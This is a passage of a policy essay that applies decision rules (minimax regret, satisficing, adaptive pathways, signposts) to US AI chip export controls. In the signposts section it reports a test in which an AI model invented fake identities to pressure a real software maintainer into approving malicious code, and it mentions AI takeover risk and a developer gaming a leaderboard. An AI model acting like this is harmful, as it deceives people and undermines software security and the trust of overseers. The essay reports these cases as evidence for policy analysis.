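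Savage adapted his rule for people in this position. He considered a group, such as a jury, whose members share values but assign different probabilities to events. For each option, every member estimates how much she would lose if the group adopted it instead of her favourite. The group then chooses the option whose largest estimated loss is smallest.

Take one adviser who puts *p* at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 60.

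| Policy | Loss as seen by the adviser at 10% | Loss as seen by the adviser at 60% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Open sales | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Adaptive | 4.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Neither adviser ranks Adaptive first, but it is the only policy neither would regard as a serious mistake. This is a better argument for using regret in export policy than the version with a single decision maker, because an interagency committee has to act together and its members already have views about the odds.

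Savage himself pointed out two drawbacks. The number of people holding a view makes no difference, so nine advisers at 10 per cent count for no more than one, and members may lie about their probabilities. If the adviser at 60 per cent claimed to be at 85, Adaptive's larger loss would rise to about 25.8 and Tight would win with 24.5. The other adviser could then restore Adaptive by falsely claiming to be at zero.

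### A policy that nobody chooses

Suppose there is a fourth policy, Severe, which bans exports and remote access even for close allies. It scores 20 in a fizzle, 20 under gradual adoption and 95 in the fast future. The best score in the fast future rises from 80 to 95, so every other policy's regret there rises by 15.

| Policy | Largest regret before Severe | Largest regret after Severe |
|---|---|---|
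| Tight controls | 40 | 40 |
| Open sales | 70 | 85 |
| Adaptive | 35 | 50 |
| Severe | – | 70 |

The minimax regret choice is now Tight instead of Adaptive, even though Severe is not chosen and nothing about Tight or Adaptive has changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of switch in 1954. Savage compared it to a shopper who asks for duck instead of chicken after learning that the butcher has goose.

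This would be a serious problem in a ministry, because the people who write the list of options want particular results. Adding any policy that scored above 85 in the fast future would move the choice from Adaptive to Tight, however badly that policy did elsewhere. An exporter could then propose subsidised chip sales that scored 105 in a fizzle, 85 under gradual adoption and zero in the fast future. That would raise Tight's largest regret to 55, above Adaptive's 50, so Adaptive would be chosen again. The choice would change both times even though neither added policy had any prospect of adoption.

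Expected value doesn't have this weakness. The threshold between Adaptive and Tight stays at *p* = 0.43 whether or not Severe is among the options, and Severe becomes the best policy only when *p* exceeds about 0.68.

A defender of regret could reply that the government learns from Severe that it could have had 95 in the fast future, so settling for 45 forgoes more than anyone had realised. This is a fair point if Severe is a newly discovered possibility, but a total ban was always possible and somebody has only written it down. Savage had a better reply for the group version. He wrote that it would not be strange for a banquet committee about to agree on chicken to compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available, since some members may have wanted goose all along. That defence works for a committee whose members sincerely favour a total ban, but not for options that somebody adds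 purely to shift the result.

### How heavily catastrophe counts

Comparing the scores across futures also assumes that a point in the fast future is worth the same as a point in a fizzle. The points mostly stand for export revenue and goodwill in a fizzle, but in the fast future they may stand for the balance of power or large numbers of lives, and there are no market prices for converting one into the other.

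If we multiply every score in the fast column of the original table by a weight *w*, Adaptive's largest regret becomes 35*w*, while Tight's stays at 40 because Tight has no regret in that column. Adaptive is therefore no longer the choice once *w* exceeds about 1.14. Someone who thinks the analysts have undervalued the fast future by 15 per cent should choose Tight under the same rule. The range suggested earlier for damage in a bad year spans a factor of 10,000, so no analyst can estimate the weight on such a future to within 14 per cent.

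The weight also matters under expected value, but its effect is gradual. Doubling it lowers the threshold between Open and Adaptive from 0.20 to 0.11, and the threshold between Adaptive and Tight from 0.43 to 0.27. Doubling the weight has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of the fast future. Two officials might therefore believe they disagree about AI forecasts when they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, or the reverse.

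Some analysts calculate relative regret by dividing each regret by the best payoff in its future. Changing *w* then has no effect, because it multiplies both the regret and the best payoff. Adaptive wins narrowly, with a largest relative regret of 43.75 per cent against Tight's 44.4. But this method treats losing half of the available benefit in a mild slump the same as losing half of it in a catastrophe, which is itself an extreme judgement about weights. The result also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 20 points from every score leaves the gaps between policies unchanged but makes Tight the winner, with 57 per cent against Adaptive's 58.

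Raising the weight favours Tight only because the table assumes that controls work in the fast future, but they may not if catching up is easy. Merging the two fast futures kept the arithmetic short but hid this possibility, so a real analysis should keep them separate.

### What comparisons of the measures have found

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues checked how often such disagreements arise in water planning. They applied eleven measures of robustness to three problems: the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. They then recorded how often two measures ranked a pair of policies in the same order.

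For maximin and minimax regret, the answer depended heavily on the problem.

| Problem | Policies | Futures | Pairs that maximin and minimax regret rank alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 72 | 125 | 46% |
| Lake Como, flooding | 19 | 28 | 98% |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 19 | 28 | 90% |
| Rhine delta, flood damage | 11 | 3,000 | 98% |
| Rhine delta, casualties | 11 | 3,000 | 89% |

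Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent agreement, so in Adelaide the ranking under one measure barely helped predict the ranking under the other. McPhail and colleagues explain that most sensible measures will rank two policies alike if one beats the other in every future, and that disagreement arises when each policy wins in some futures. The chip policies can produce such disagreement because Open sales and Tight controls are each best in a future where the other is worst. In the chip table, maximin and minimax regret agree on two of the three pairs of policies and disagree on the pair that decides the choice.

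McPhail and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons, which also had mixed results. Lempert and Collins found in 2007 that expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based version of RDM led to similar results. In 2015 Herman and colleagues found that the choice of measure could change the decision considerably, although their two regret measures tended to agree. *How robust is a robust policy?* tests five measures on European energy policy and recommends using several, particularly ones that report average performance separately from its spread.

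McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing the measure to fit the problem. Satisficing suits a hard requirement, such as a city's need for enough water, and regret suits a worry about spending too much on plant that turns out to be unnecessary. Export policy involves both concerns, since a minimum lead over a rival resembles the water requirement and lost sales resemble the wasted plant. Officials could reasonably set a minimum standard for security and then compare the remaining policies by their regret in trade, though they would still have to defend the minimum.

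### Regret in climate economics

Climate economists have used minimax regret for a similar problem, in which rival models of the economy and climate recommend different policies. They usually assign each model a probability and average the results. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) instead proposed choosing the policy that minimises the largest regret across the models, which avoids weighting them. They tried the method on a simple climate-economy model.

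They later added a disagreement over the discount rate, which sets how much future benefits and losses count today. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) gives two yearly discount factors from the literature. The widely used DICE model assumes 0.985, while the economist Nicholas Stern argued for 0.999 on ethical grounds. A loss a century away counts for 22 per cent of its size under the first and 90 per cent under the second. This disagreement is about values, so more data on the climate would not settle it. Regret analysis can include both factors, much as an analyst of chip policy could include several weights on catastrophe.

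Rezai and Van der Ploeg (2017) took climate sceptics' views into account. Their companion paper, *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, used three established climate models and a fourth representing a sceptic's views, and worked out policies under maximin, minimax regret and an optimistic rule that considers only the best case. In the main paper, they varied how strongly policy makers dislike not knowing which model is right, from not at all (equivalent to expected value) to without limit (equivalent to maximin). They conclude that pricing carbon is the robust response even as scepticism grows.

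The sceptic's model serves the same purpose as the fizzle column. Including it let Rezai and Van der Ploeg address sceptics without first converting them, and a chip analysis that left out the fizzle column would likewise fail to address exporters. Climate modellers have an advantage, because physics limits how far their models can diverge and most damage can be given at least a rough price. AI analysts have much less to constrain the fast column, and the result depends on that column.

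### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Users of RDM recommend satisficing more often than any other decision rule, and philosophers have begun to ask whether it is defensible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that when uncertainty is severe, trying to maximise expected value "may be self-deceptive". They recommend deciding what outcome is good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances, which is known as robust satisficing.

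*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the argument in detail. The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view on climate policy, arguing that governments should make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because that guess could be wrong, and the policy that is best for one set of probabilities could be disastrous for another that fits the evidence equally well. For example, an official who guessed that *p* was 15 per cent would choose Open sales, but if the right figure was 60 per cent, she would have given up 28 points on average.

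Critics answer that satisficing contains hidden probabilities. An analyst who says that a policy succeeds in "most" futures has to count them, which weights them equally, as equal probabilities would. The result can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the futures. In the chip table, with a minimum score of 60, Open passes in two futures and Tight in one. If the analyst splits the fast future into its two original parts and keeps the same scores in each, both policies pass in two. The split would not affect maximin or minimax regret, because repeating a column doesn't change any policy's worst payoff or largest regret.

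Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence, in which an analyst counts the probability estimates that the evidence allows instead of the futures themselves. If the evidence is too vague to support any single estimate, then none of them is the true one, so weighting them does not give each a chance of being true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, and they concede that it does not help anyone who counts futures, since exactly one future will happen. The RDM results for the American lead were counts of futures, so the objection applies to them.

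Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why an analyst should consider whether a policy is "good enough", rather than only count how often it is the best. Suppose twelve advisers have estimates of *p* that run from 5 to 60 per cent in steps of five. If each votes for the policy with the highest expected payoff, Adaptive gets five votes, Tight four and Open three. If Adaptive is then divided into two nearly identical versions, one with inspectors and one with electronic location checks, its five votes split three to two and Tight wins with four.

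Under approval voting, each adviser votes for every policy she finds acceptable. If advisers accept any policy with an expected payoff of at least 60, Adaptive gets eleven votes and the other two get seven each. Splitting Adaptive into two versions does not hurt its chances, because supporters of one version can also vote for the other. This matters because an analyst can split any policy into any number of variants.

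The defence works only if a policy's acceptability doesn't depend on which other policies are on the list. RDM analysts usually define acceptability by regret, so adding Severe can change which policies pass. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, not just by comparison with what a government might have achieved. If a runaway greenhouse effect were unavoidable, every policy would have zero regret even though the planet would be uninhabitable.

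Lempert and his colleagues prefer regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. That is a realistic account of what officials want, but a weak reason for the public to want the same. A fixed standard also has a problem, because somebody has to set it. If the twelve advisers required an expected payoff of 75 instead of 60, Open would win with three votes to Adaptive's two. Mogensen and Thorstad also accept that voting methods without a threshold might be better than approval voting.

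Helgeson thinks that philosophers have concentrated on the wrong stage of decision-making. Rules such as maximin and expected value apply only to a finished table of policies and futures, whereas the applied methods mostly help people build the table and improve the options in it. The example supports him. If better monitoring and a quicker response raised Adaptive's score in the fast future from 45 to 65, its largest regret would fall from 35 to 15, and it would win under maximin as well. It would have the highest expected value for any *p* between about 13 and 64 per cent. It would remain the minimax-regret choice if Severe were added to the table, and for any weight on the fast future up to about 2.7. This improvement would remove most of the disagreement between the rules. Whether a government can achieve it depends on how early it notices that AI is accelerating and how quickly it can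 act.

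## Adaptive pathways: what to do first and what to keep available

The Adaptive policy did well in several of the regret comparisons, but those comparisons included only its scores. To adopt it, a government would have to decide what to do first, what would make it change course, and what to prepare in the meantime. Planners work this out by drawing adaptive pathways.

*Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) combines pathways with regret analysis. It groups possible routes for an energy system by the state the system reaches, whether in 2030 or 2050, and looks for the conditions under which each strategy has the lowest regret. The chip example has similar switching points. Open sales has the lowest expected regret until the probability of the fast future passes about 20 per cent. Above that, Adaptive has the lowest. Nobody can observe that probability, so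 a usable plan needs conditions that officials can check.

### How the method works

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, merged two earlier planning methods and illustrated the result with Dutch water management. Applied to any policy, the main steps are:

1. State the objectives precisely enough that anyone can tell when a policy misses them.
2. Find each policy's tipping point, the condition at which it no longer meets an objective.
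3. List the policies that could take over at that point, and find their tipping points too.
4. Draw a map of the routes that keep meeting the objectives.
5. Compare the routes' costs and side effects, choose the first actions, and start preparing the later ones.

The map looks like a metro map, with a line for each policy, a terminus at its tipping point and interchanges where planners can switch. In the example that Haasnoot and colleagues draw, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and any of four actions can replace it. Actions A and D would work for the next hundred years in every climate scenario. Action C would do so in all but one scenario, while action B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again. All nine routes on the map meet the minimum standard, so decision makers choose between them by comparing their costs and side effects,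 which are listed in a scorecard beside the map.

Planners can also strengthen the first policy before anything goes wrong. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four ways of doing this, all of which apply to chip policy. Mitigating actions reduce likely harms, as inspections do for smuggling. Hedging actions cover harms that may never occur, such as a developer abandoning a data centre after the grid company has built a line to it. Seizing actions take advantage of likely opportunities, such as selling more chips to allies that accept inspections. Shaping actions improve the policy's chances of success, as research on better inspection tools might.

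### From a condition to a date

A dike built for one metre of sea-level rise fails at one metre, whether the sea gets there in 2070 or 2150. Planners therefore first identify the condition under which a policy fails, then use scenarios to estimate when that condition might occur. The date can be approximate. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point reached in 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. New forecasts change the date but not the rest of the plan, which would help export officials, since some AI forecasters revise their dates every few months.

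For AI the range of dates is much wider in proportion. The largest cluster that a Chinese company can rent without a licence under the November 2026 rule, about 333 B200 chips, would take 10.6 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Suppose the objective is that nobody can use such a cluster to match a model of that size in less than a year. The limit reaches its tipping point when better algorithms have cut the compute required by a factor of 10.6. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then:

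*Years until the tipping point = log(10.6) ÷ log(g)*

The table applies this to the four futures described earlier. The last column shows how much longer the rule would last if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut the limit by 90%, to about 33 chips.

| Future | Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Limit stops working after | Extra time from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 1.5 times | 5.8 years (late 2032) | 5.7 years |
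| Gradual adoption | 3 times | 2.1 years (early 2029) | 2.1 years |
| Transformative AI, durable lead | 10 times | 12 months (end of 2027) | 12 months |
| Fast progress, easy catch-up | 20 times | 9 months (autumn 2027) | 9 months |

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers get each improvement as soon as the leader does, so the real dates would be somewhat later. Even so, the same condition could arrive in 2027 or in 2032. BIS also needs lead time to detect a change, decide on a response and put it into effect. If that takes a year, BIS would have to start now to be ready in the transformative future, and would already be too late if progress is fast and catching up is easy.

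Cutting the limit resembles action B on the metro map. It stays effective for years in a fizzle, where it matters least, but for a year or less in the two fast futures. After one cut, BIS would be policing clusters of about four servers. Officials would eventually need another kind of policy, and the map should show it.

### A pathway map for chip diffusion

The map below has four illustrative objectives. Chinese developers should stay at least six months behind the leading American models. Officials should be able to account for nearly all exported chips. Most foreign buyers should keep choosing American suppliers. No developer in any country should build AI systems it cannot control. The fourth objective is included because a lead over China does not prevent accidents at American developers.

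| Step | Condition that ends it | Where to go next | Preparation the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted licences and monitoring (start here) | AI stalls, so controls cost customers and protect little | Looser sales | Chip registry, inspectors, staff who can test models |
| | Rented chips help cut the lead to less than six months | Tighter limits on remote access | |
| | AI becomes dangerous whoever builds it | Negotiated limit | |
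| Looser sales | Progress resumes, or resold chips reach military users | Targeted licences | Sales contracts with staged delivery and inspection rights |
| Tighter limits on remote access | Chinese chips or copying replace the lost compute | Looser sales, or a negotiated limit if the danger is high | Legal power over rentals inside the United States, identity checks on customers, matching rules in allied countries |
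| Negotiated limit with other states | Inspectors cannot rule out hidden data centres, or a party breaks the terms | Tighter limits on remote access | Tested verification technology, intelligence on foreign data centres, regular talks with Beijing |

The United States is now roughly at the start of this map, but it may not stay there long. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months and report a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If that claim is right, Chinese developers were already using rented chips for their best work before the November rule, and the condition for tighter limits on remote access could soon be met.

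The negotiated limit would be one of the routes that Haasnoot and colleagues draw as dashed lines because they are closed in some scenarios. Such a limit requires each government to check how the other uses its chips without learning its secrets. Methods under study include rerunning a small sample of a data centre's work, much as a tax inspector checks a few receipts, and inferring the type of work from the building's power use. None of these methods is mature, and Fist and colleagues say that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Until the technology is ready, any agreement would depend mostly on intelligence agencies.

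The map also helps officials choose their first actions, because some preparations are useful on several branches. A chip registry would let BIS see who holds American hardware if controls are loosened and trace missing chips if they are tightened. A negotiated limit would require much the same record. Legal power over domestic rentals is useful on only one branch, but Congress may take years to grant it, so officials have to seek it before they need it.

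Because rivals react to policy, planners need to recalculate the dates on a chip map for each route. For example, tighter limits on remote access might push China to build more of its own chips, which would bring the tipping point for those limits closer.

### Lock-in and option value

The order of steps matters because some decisions are hard to reverse. If a government loosened limits on chip sales and later tightened them, it could not recall the chips already sold, while if it tightened them first, it might find that former customers had signed long contracts elsewhere. Planners call this lock-in: an early choice removes later options or makes them much more expensive. Haasnoot and colleagues trace concern about lock-in to writers such as David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people who cannot foresee a technology's side effects should favour decisions they can correct.

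Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice available until she knows more. In the simplest version of the Malaysian sale, approval gained 1 unit if AI did not accelerate and lost 9 if it did, while refusal was worth zero. If the chance of acceleration is 5 per cent, approving now is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5 units on average. Suppose the official can instead wait a year and learn whether AI has accelerated, but the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. She then approves the sale and gains 0.8 units if AI has not accelerated, and refuses if it has. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76 units on average. This is 0.26 more than approving now, so the option to decide later is worth 0.26 units.

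That result depends on how long the buyer will wait and how reliable the warning is. She should approve the sale now if delay would lose more than about 47 per cent of the benefit, perhaps because the buyer would probably choose a Chinese supplier. If she would miss half of all accelerations, the value of waiting falls to about 0.54, barely better than immediate approval. Delay that brings no new information only costs money, and some slow licensing deserves that criticism.

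Waiting to start a construction project tends to remove options. Fist and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy review that put the average time from first plans to a working transmission line at about a decade. A government that waits to see whether AI needs the power will not have it in time. It could keep the option more cheaply than by building now if it secured permits and land early and postponed the expensive construction. The same group proposes a fund, paid for partly by data-centre developers, that would hedge against AI growth falling short by protecting other electricity customers if a promised facility never opened.

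Legal powers also take time to create. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an agency that discovers a gap in its authority during a crisis may have to manage without the missing power. A law can also close off options. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock object that the ban would have taken away the states' powers without creating any federal ones, and that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it. They would let federal law override state law only after the federal government has decided how to regulate a given problem.

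### Actions recommended for every future

Several groups have published lists of actions to take whatever happens with AI. A low-regret action is one whose regret is small in every future considered. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States and ends with several "no-regret" steps as initial foundations. "No-regret" is a stronger term because, taken literally, it means a step must be at least as good as the alternatives in every future. Few measures that cost money meet that standard, because in a bad enough fizzle the government would have done better to keep the money.

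Sarma and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing policies into two groups. The first group is robust across scenarios and includes investments in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums where governments can coordinate. The second group is timeline-contingent. Strict safety requirements in the next year or two, for example, make sense only if AI arrives early, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it arrives late. They ask officials to state their assumptions about timing openly and to plan for reassessing the policies as evidence comes in.

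The longest list, with 23 recommendations, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control its speed if it became dangerous. IFP was unsure that pacing would be wise but thought it sensible to prepare. Its recommendations are meant to target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if automated research and its dangers never arrive. They are also meant to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes the benefit as giving governments more options.

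The table shows how four of the recommendations perform in the two most distant futures. The costs come from Fist and colleagues, except for the lost sales, which are based on Nvidia's licensed revenue from China in its most recent quarter.

| Action | Main cost | In a fizzle | In transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body | $84 million a year | Some specialists have too little to do, though existing models still need testing | The cost is trivial, but 184 staff may be too few |
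| Build a secure data centre for model weights | $277–345 million at full scale | The government owns a more secure site than it needs | A rival finds it harder to erase the lead by theft |
| Develop verification technology | Tens of millions for a test cluster, more for a pilot data centre | Most of the money is wasted | A negotiated limit becomes possible, if the technology is ready |
| Close the gaps in chip controls | Up to $2.4 billion of sales a quarter, plus goodwill | Exporters lose customers for little gain in security | The lead grows by several months |

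If verification research cost $100 million, the first three actions would together cost less than $900 million over five years, which is under half of one quarter's licensed chip sales to China. These actions are low-regret even if most of the money is wasted.

Tighter chip controls are harder to defend as low-regret. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, and that closing the gaps in controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the ratio to well over a hundred. In the small model of the American lead, raising the ratio from ten to a hundred doubles the lead from 8 months to 16. This result is broadly consistent with Fist and colleagues' estimate of several extra months, but it depends on the model's assumption that compute determines the lead.

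They also argue that refusing to sell chips to China loses no revenue, because chips are scarce and every chip sold there is one that an American company cannot use. This holds while demand exceeds supply. In a fizzle, demand would fall, manufacturers would have chips they could not sell, and each refused sale would lose them the full price of the chip.

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of futures. IFP tests its recommendations against a world in which AI research is never fully automated, but AI could still be valuable to armies and spies in that world, so a fizzle is a harsher test. Under Sarma and colleagues' division, tighter chip controls are timeline-contingent and should be on the map as a conditional branch. This fits the regret table, where Tight controls had a regret of 40 in the fizzle column.

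### What it costs to keep options open

Winter and Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, want governments to go much further in preparing. Under their "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well later. The proposal assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it somehow. Because the institutions take years to build, governments would have to start before the need is obvious. The policies include reporting duties, whistleblower protections, model testing, better security at AI companies and "if-then" rules that apply only once a stated condition occurs.

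The radical part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the other 5 per cent would justify its cost a thousand times over. That requires success to be worth 20,000 times the cost. For a year of CAISI's proposed budget, this is about $1.7 trillion, which is conceivable if the centre helped to prevent a catastrophe. For a $100 billion programme, it is $2,000 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year. The larger programme could still be worthwhile, because at those odds it would break even if success were worth $2 trillion, but someone would have to show that it could produce that much. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of precaution, and that resources spent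 on speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems.

Staff capacity may be a tighter constraint than money. CAISI appears by name in seven of IFP's 23 recommendations and BIS in four, and auditors have already found BIS overstretched. Each task might be low-regret on its own, but the whole list could overwhelm the people responsible for it. Winter and Bullock concede that governments struggle to hire AI specialists because private employers can pay many times more. They suggest a reserve corps of outside experts that the government could call on in an emergency.

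Preparation can also give officials powers that they misuse. An agency with new authority may look for reasons to use it, and rules that officials can change quickly give the public less time to comment, as happened with the November rule. A government might also turn its powers on political opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list, even though the classic AI disasters would call for fast executive action. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract. Their main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, which helps less when those politicians are abusing the power.

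This is a reason to prepare narrow powers as part of the pathway map. Congress could authorise BIS to require licences for large domestic rentals of computing power by foreign-controlled companies, with an expiry date and regular reports, without giving the president general control over data centres. The narrow power would be less useful in a surprise, and I don't expect everyone to accept that trade-off.

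### If there is little time

A map with several steps depends on having time to take them. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to help. If an AI company automates its research during 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, new inspectors might still be in training and the verification technology might still be a prototype. The government would have to work with the powers and staff it had at the start of the year.

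Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives planners a reason not to concentrate on early arrival at the expense of later steps. It compares how much good effort could do if AI systems take over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Early arrival offers more chances to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because fewer people will have worked on it by then. But Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because a rapid takeoff makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Preventing a takeover therefore saves more in the 2035 case. At the upper estimate, cutting the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

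If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, the required ratio would double, from 1.3–1.5 to 2.6–3.

Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policy makers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, since skilled people will be the bottleneck. Funders may do more good by focusing on timelines closer to ten years, which leave time to build organisations and train staff. Work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, is most valuable if full automation is more than ten years away. Forethought calls its analysis a rough note and has limited confidence in the conclusions. The values in the analysis also depend on a judgement that a future with more Chinese influence would be worse, and the analysis mostly covers how private donors and researchers should use their resources.

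The division between people and money carries over to compute policy fairly well. Officials who already understand chip enforcement and model testing could spend 2027 on measures that might work that year, such as the registry, reporting duties and a plan for responding if a company announces that it has automated its research. New money could go to verification, training inspectors and electricity. Forethought warns that postponing work aimed at long timelines can have drawbacks, and power lines are a clear example. At the average pace, a line begun now would open around 2036, and one begun in 2030 would open around 2040.

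## Signposts and triggers for revising policy

An official who follows the pathway map for chip diffusion has to notice when the current step is about to stop working. She might watch the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a signpost, an indicator that helps her judge which future is unfolding or whether a policy still works. A trigger is a value of the signpost at which a specified review or action begins.

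A policymaker can set a review trigger and an action trigger on the same signpost. If the lead falls to nine months, officials have 30 days to meet and reconsider the limits on remote access. If it falls to six months, the limits tighten. On Fist and colleagues' estimate of an eight-month lead, the review would already be due.

A review takes a few weeks of staff time, so an uncertain signpost reading is enough to justify one. Tightening limits requires better evidence because it drives away customers who may not return.

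### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost should have some plausible reading that would change what officials do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Those figures are useful to a government deciding whether to support new power lines, but are little help in judging whether rented chips let Chinese developers catch up. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They would tie help for workers to job losses and wages.

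The signpost also has to change early. Serious incidents often come too late, though near misses can come in time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a near miss in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, invented fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The incident gave governments a warning, and the institute has found no evidence that it caused real-world harm.

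The usefulness of AI tools is hard to measure. A 2025 trial by METR found that they slowed experienced programmers down, and METR began a larger trial in August that year. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new data are unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gained most from the tools were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the tools look less useful than they were. Surveys have other problems. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey on AI use was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

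Developers can also game a signpost or train towards it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard under the name of a different public release. Even without gaming, benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, the best score rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023, and a few points now separate the leading models.

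Finally, the government must be able to obtain the data a signpost depends on. Companies' strongest models are often internal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump followed by progress at the old pace, whereas its internal models show that the pace itself has risen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

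The table applies these tests to eight signposts for compute policy. The task-length trend comes from METR's research, as reported by Newsroom America in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

| Signpost | Latest reading | Source | Policy it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to AI research | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | METR | Reporting duties; limits on remote access | Most of the evidence is secret |
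| Length of tasks AI completes alone | Doubling every four months | Newsroom America | Model testing; terms of staged sales | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
| Capability per unit of compute | Compute needed falls 3 to 60 times a year | Barnett | Size of the remote-access limit | Estimates differ twentyfold |
| Gap between US and Chinese models | About eight months | Fist and colleagues | Export licences; limits on remote access | One release can move it by months |
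| Chinese chip output | Huawei makes 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States | Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute | Controls on chipmaking machines | Chinese secrecy |
| Smuggled chips | More than 1.5 gigawatts in total | SemiAnalysis | Inspections; location checks | Nobody can count a hidden trade well |
| AI revenue and investment | OpenAI at about $50 billion a year, flat for two months | Fortune | Looser sales; public support for data centres | Companies choose what to count |
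| Serious incidents | Fake identities used against a software maintainer in a UK test | Bot Mutiny | Talks on a negotiated limit | Often too late, and depends on disclosure |

None of the signposts in the table passes every test. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment among the most robust signals available, but spending on chips does not measure what is achieved with them. The signpost in the first row is the most relevant if AI advances quickly, but it is also the hardest for a government to check.

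### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at this so far. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4.

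METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help.

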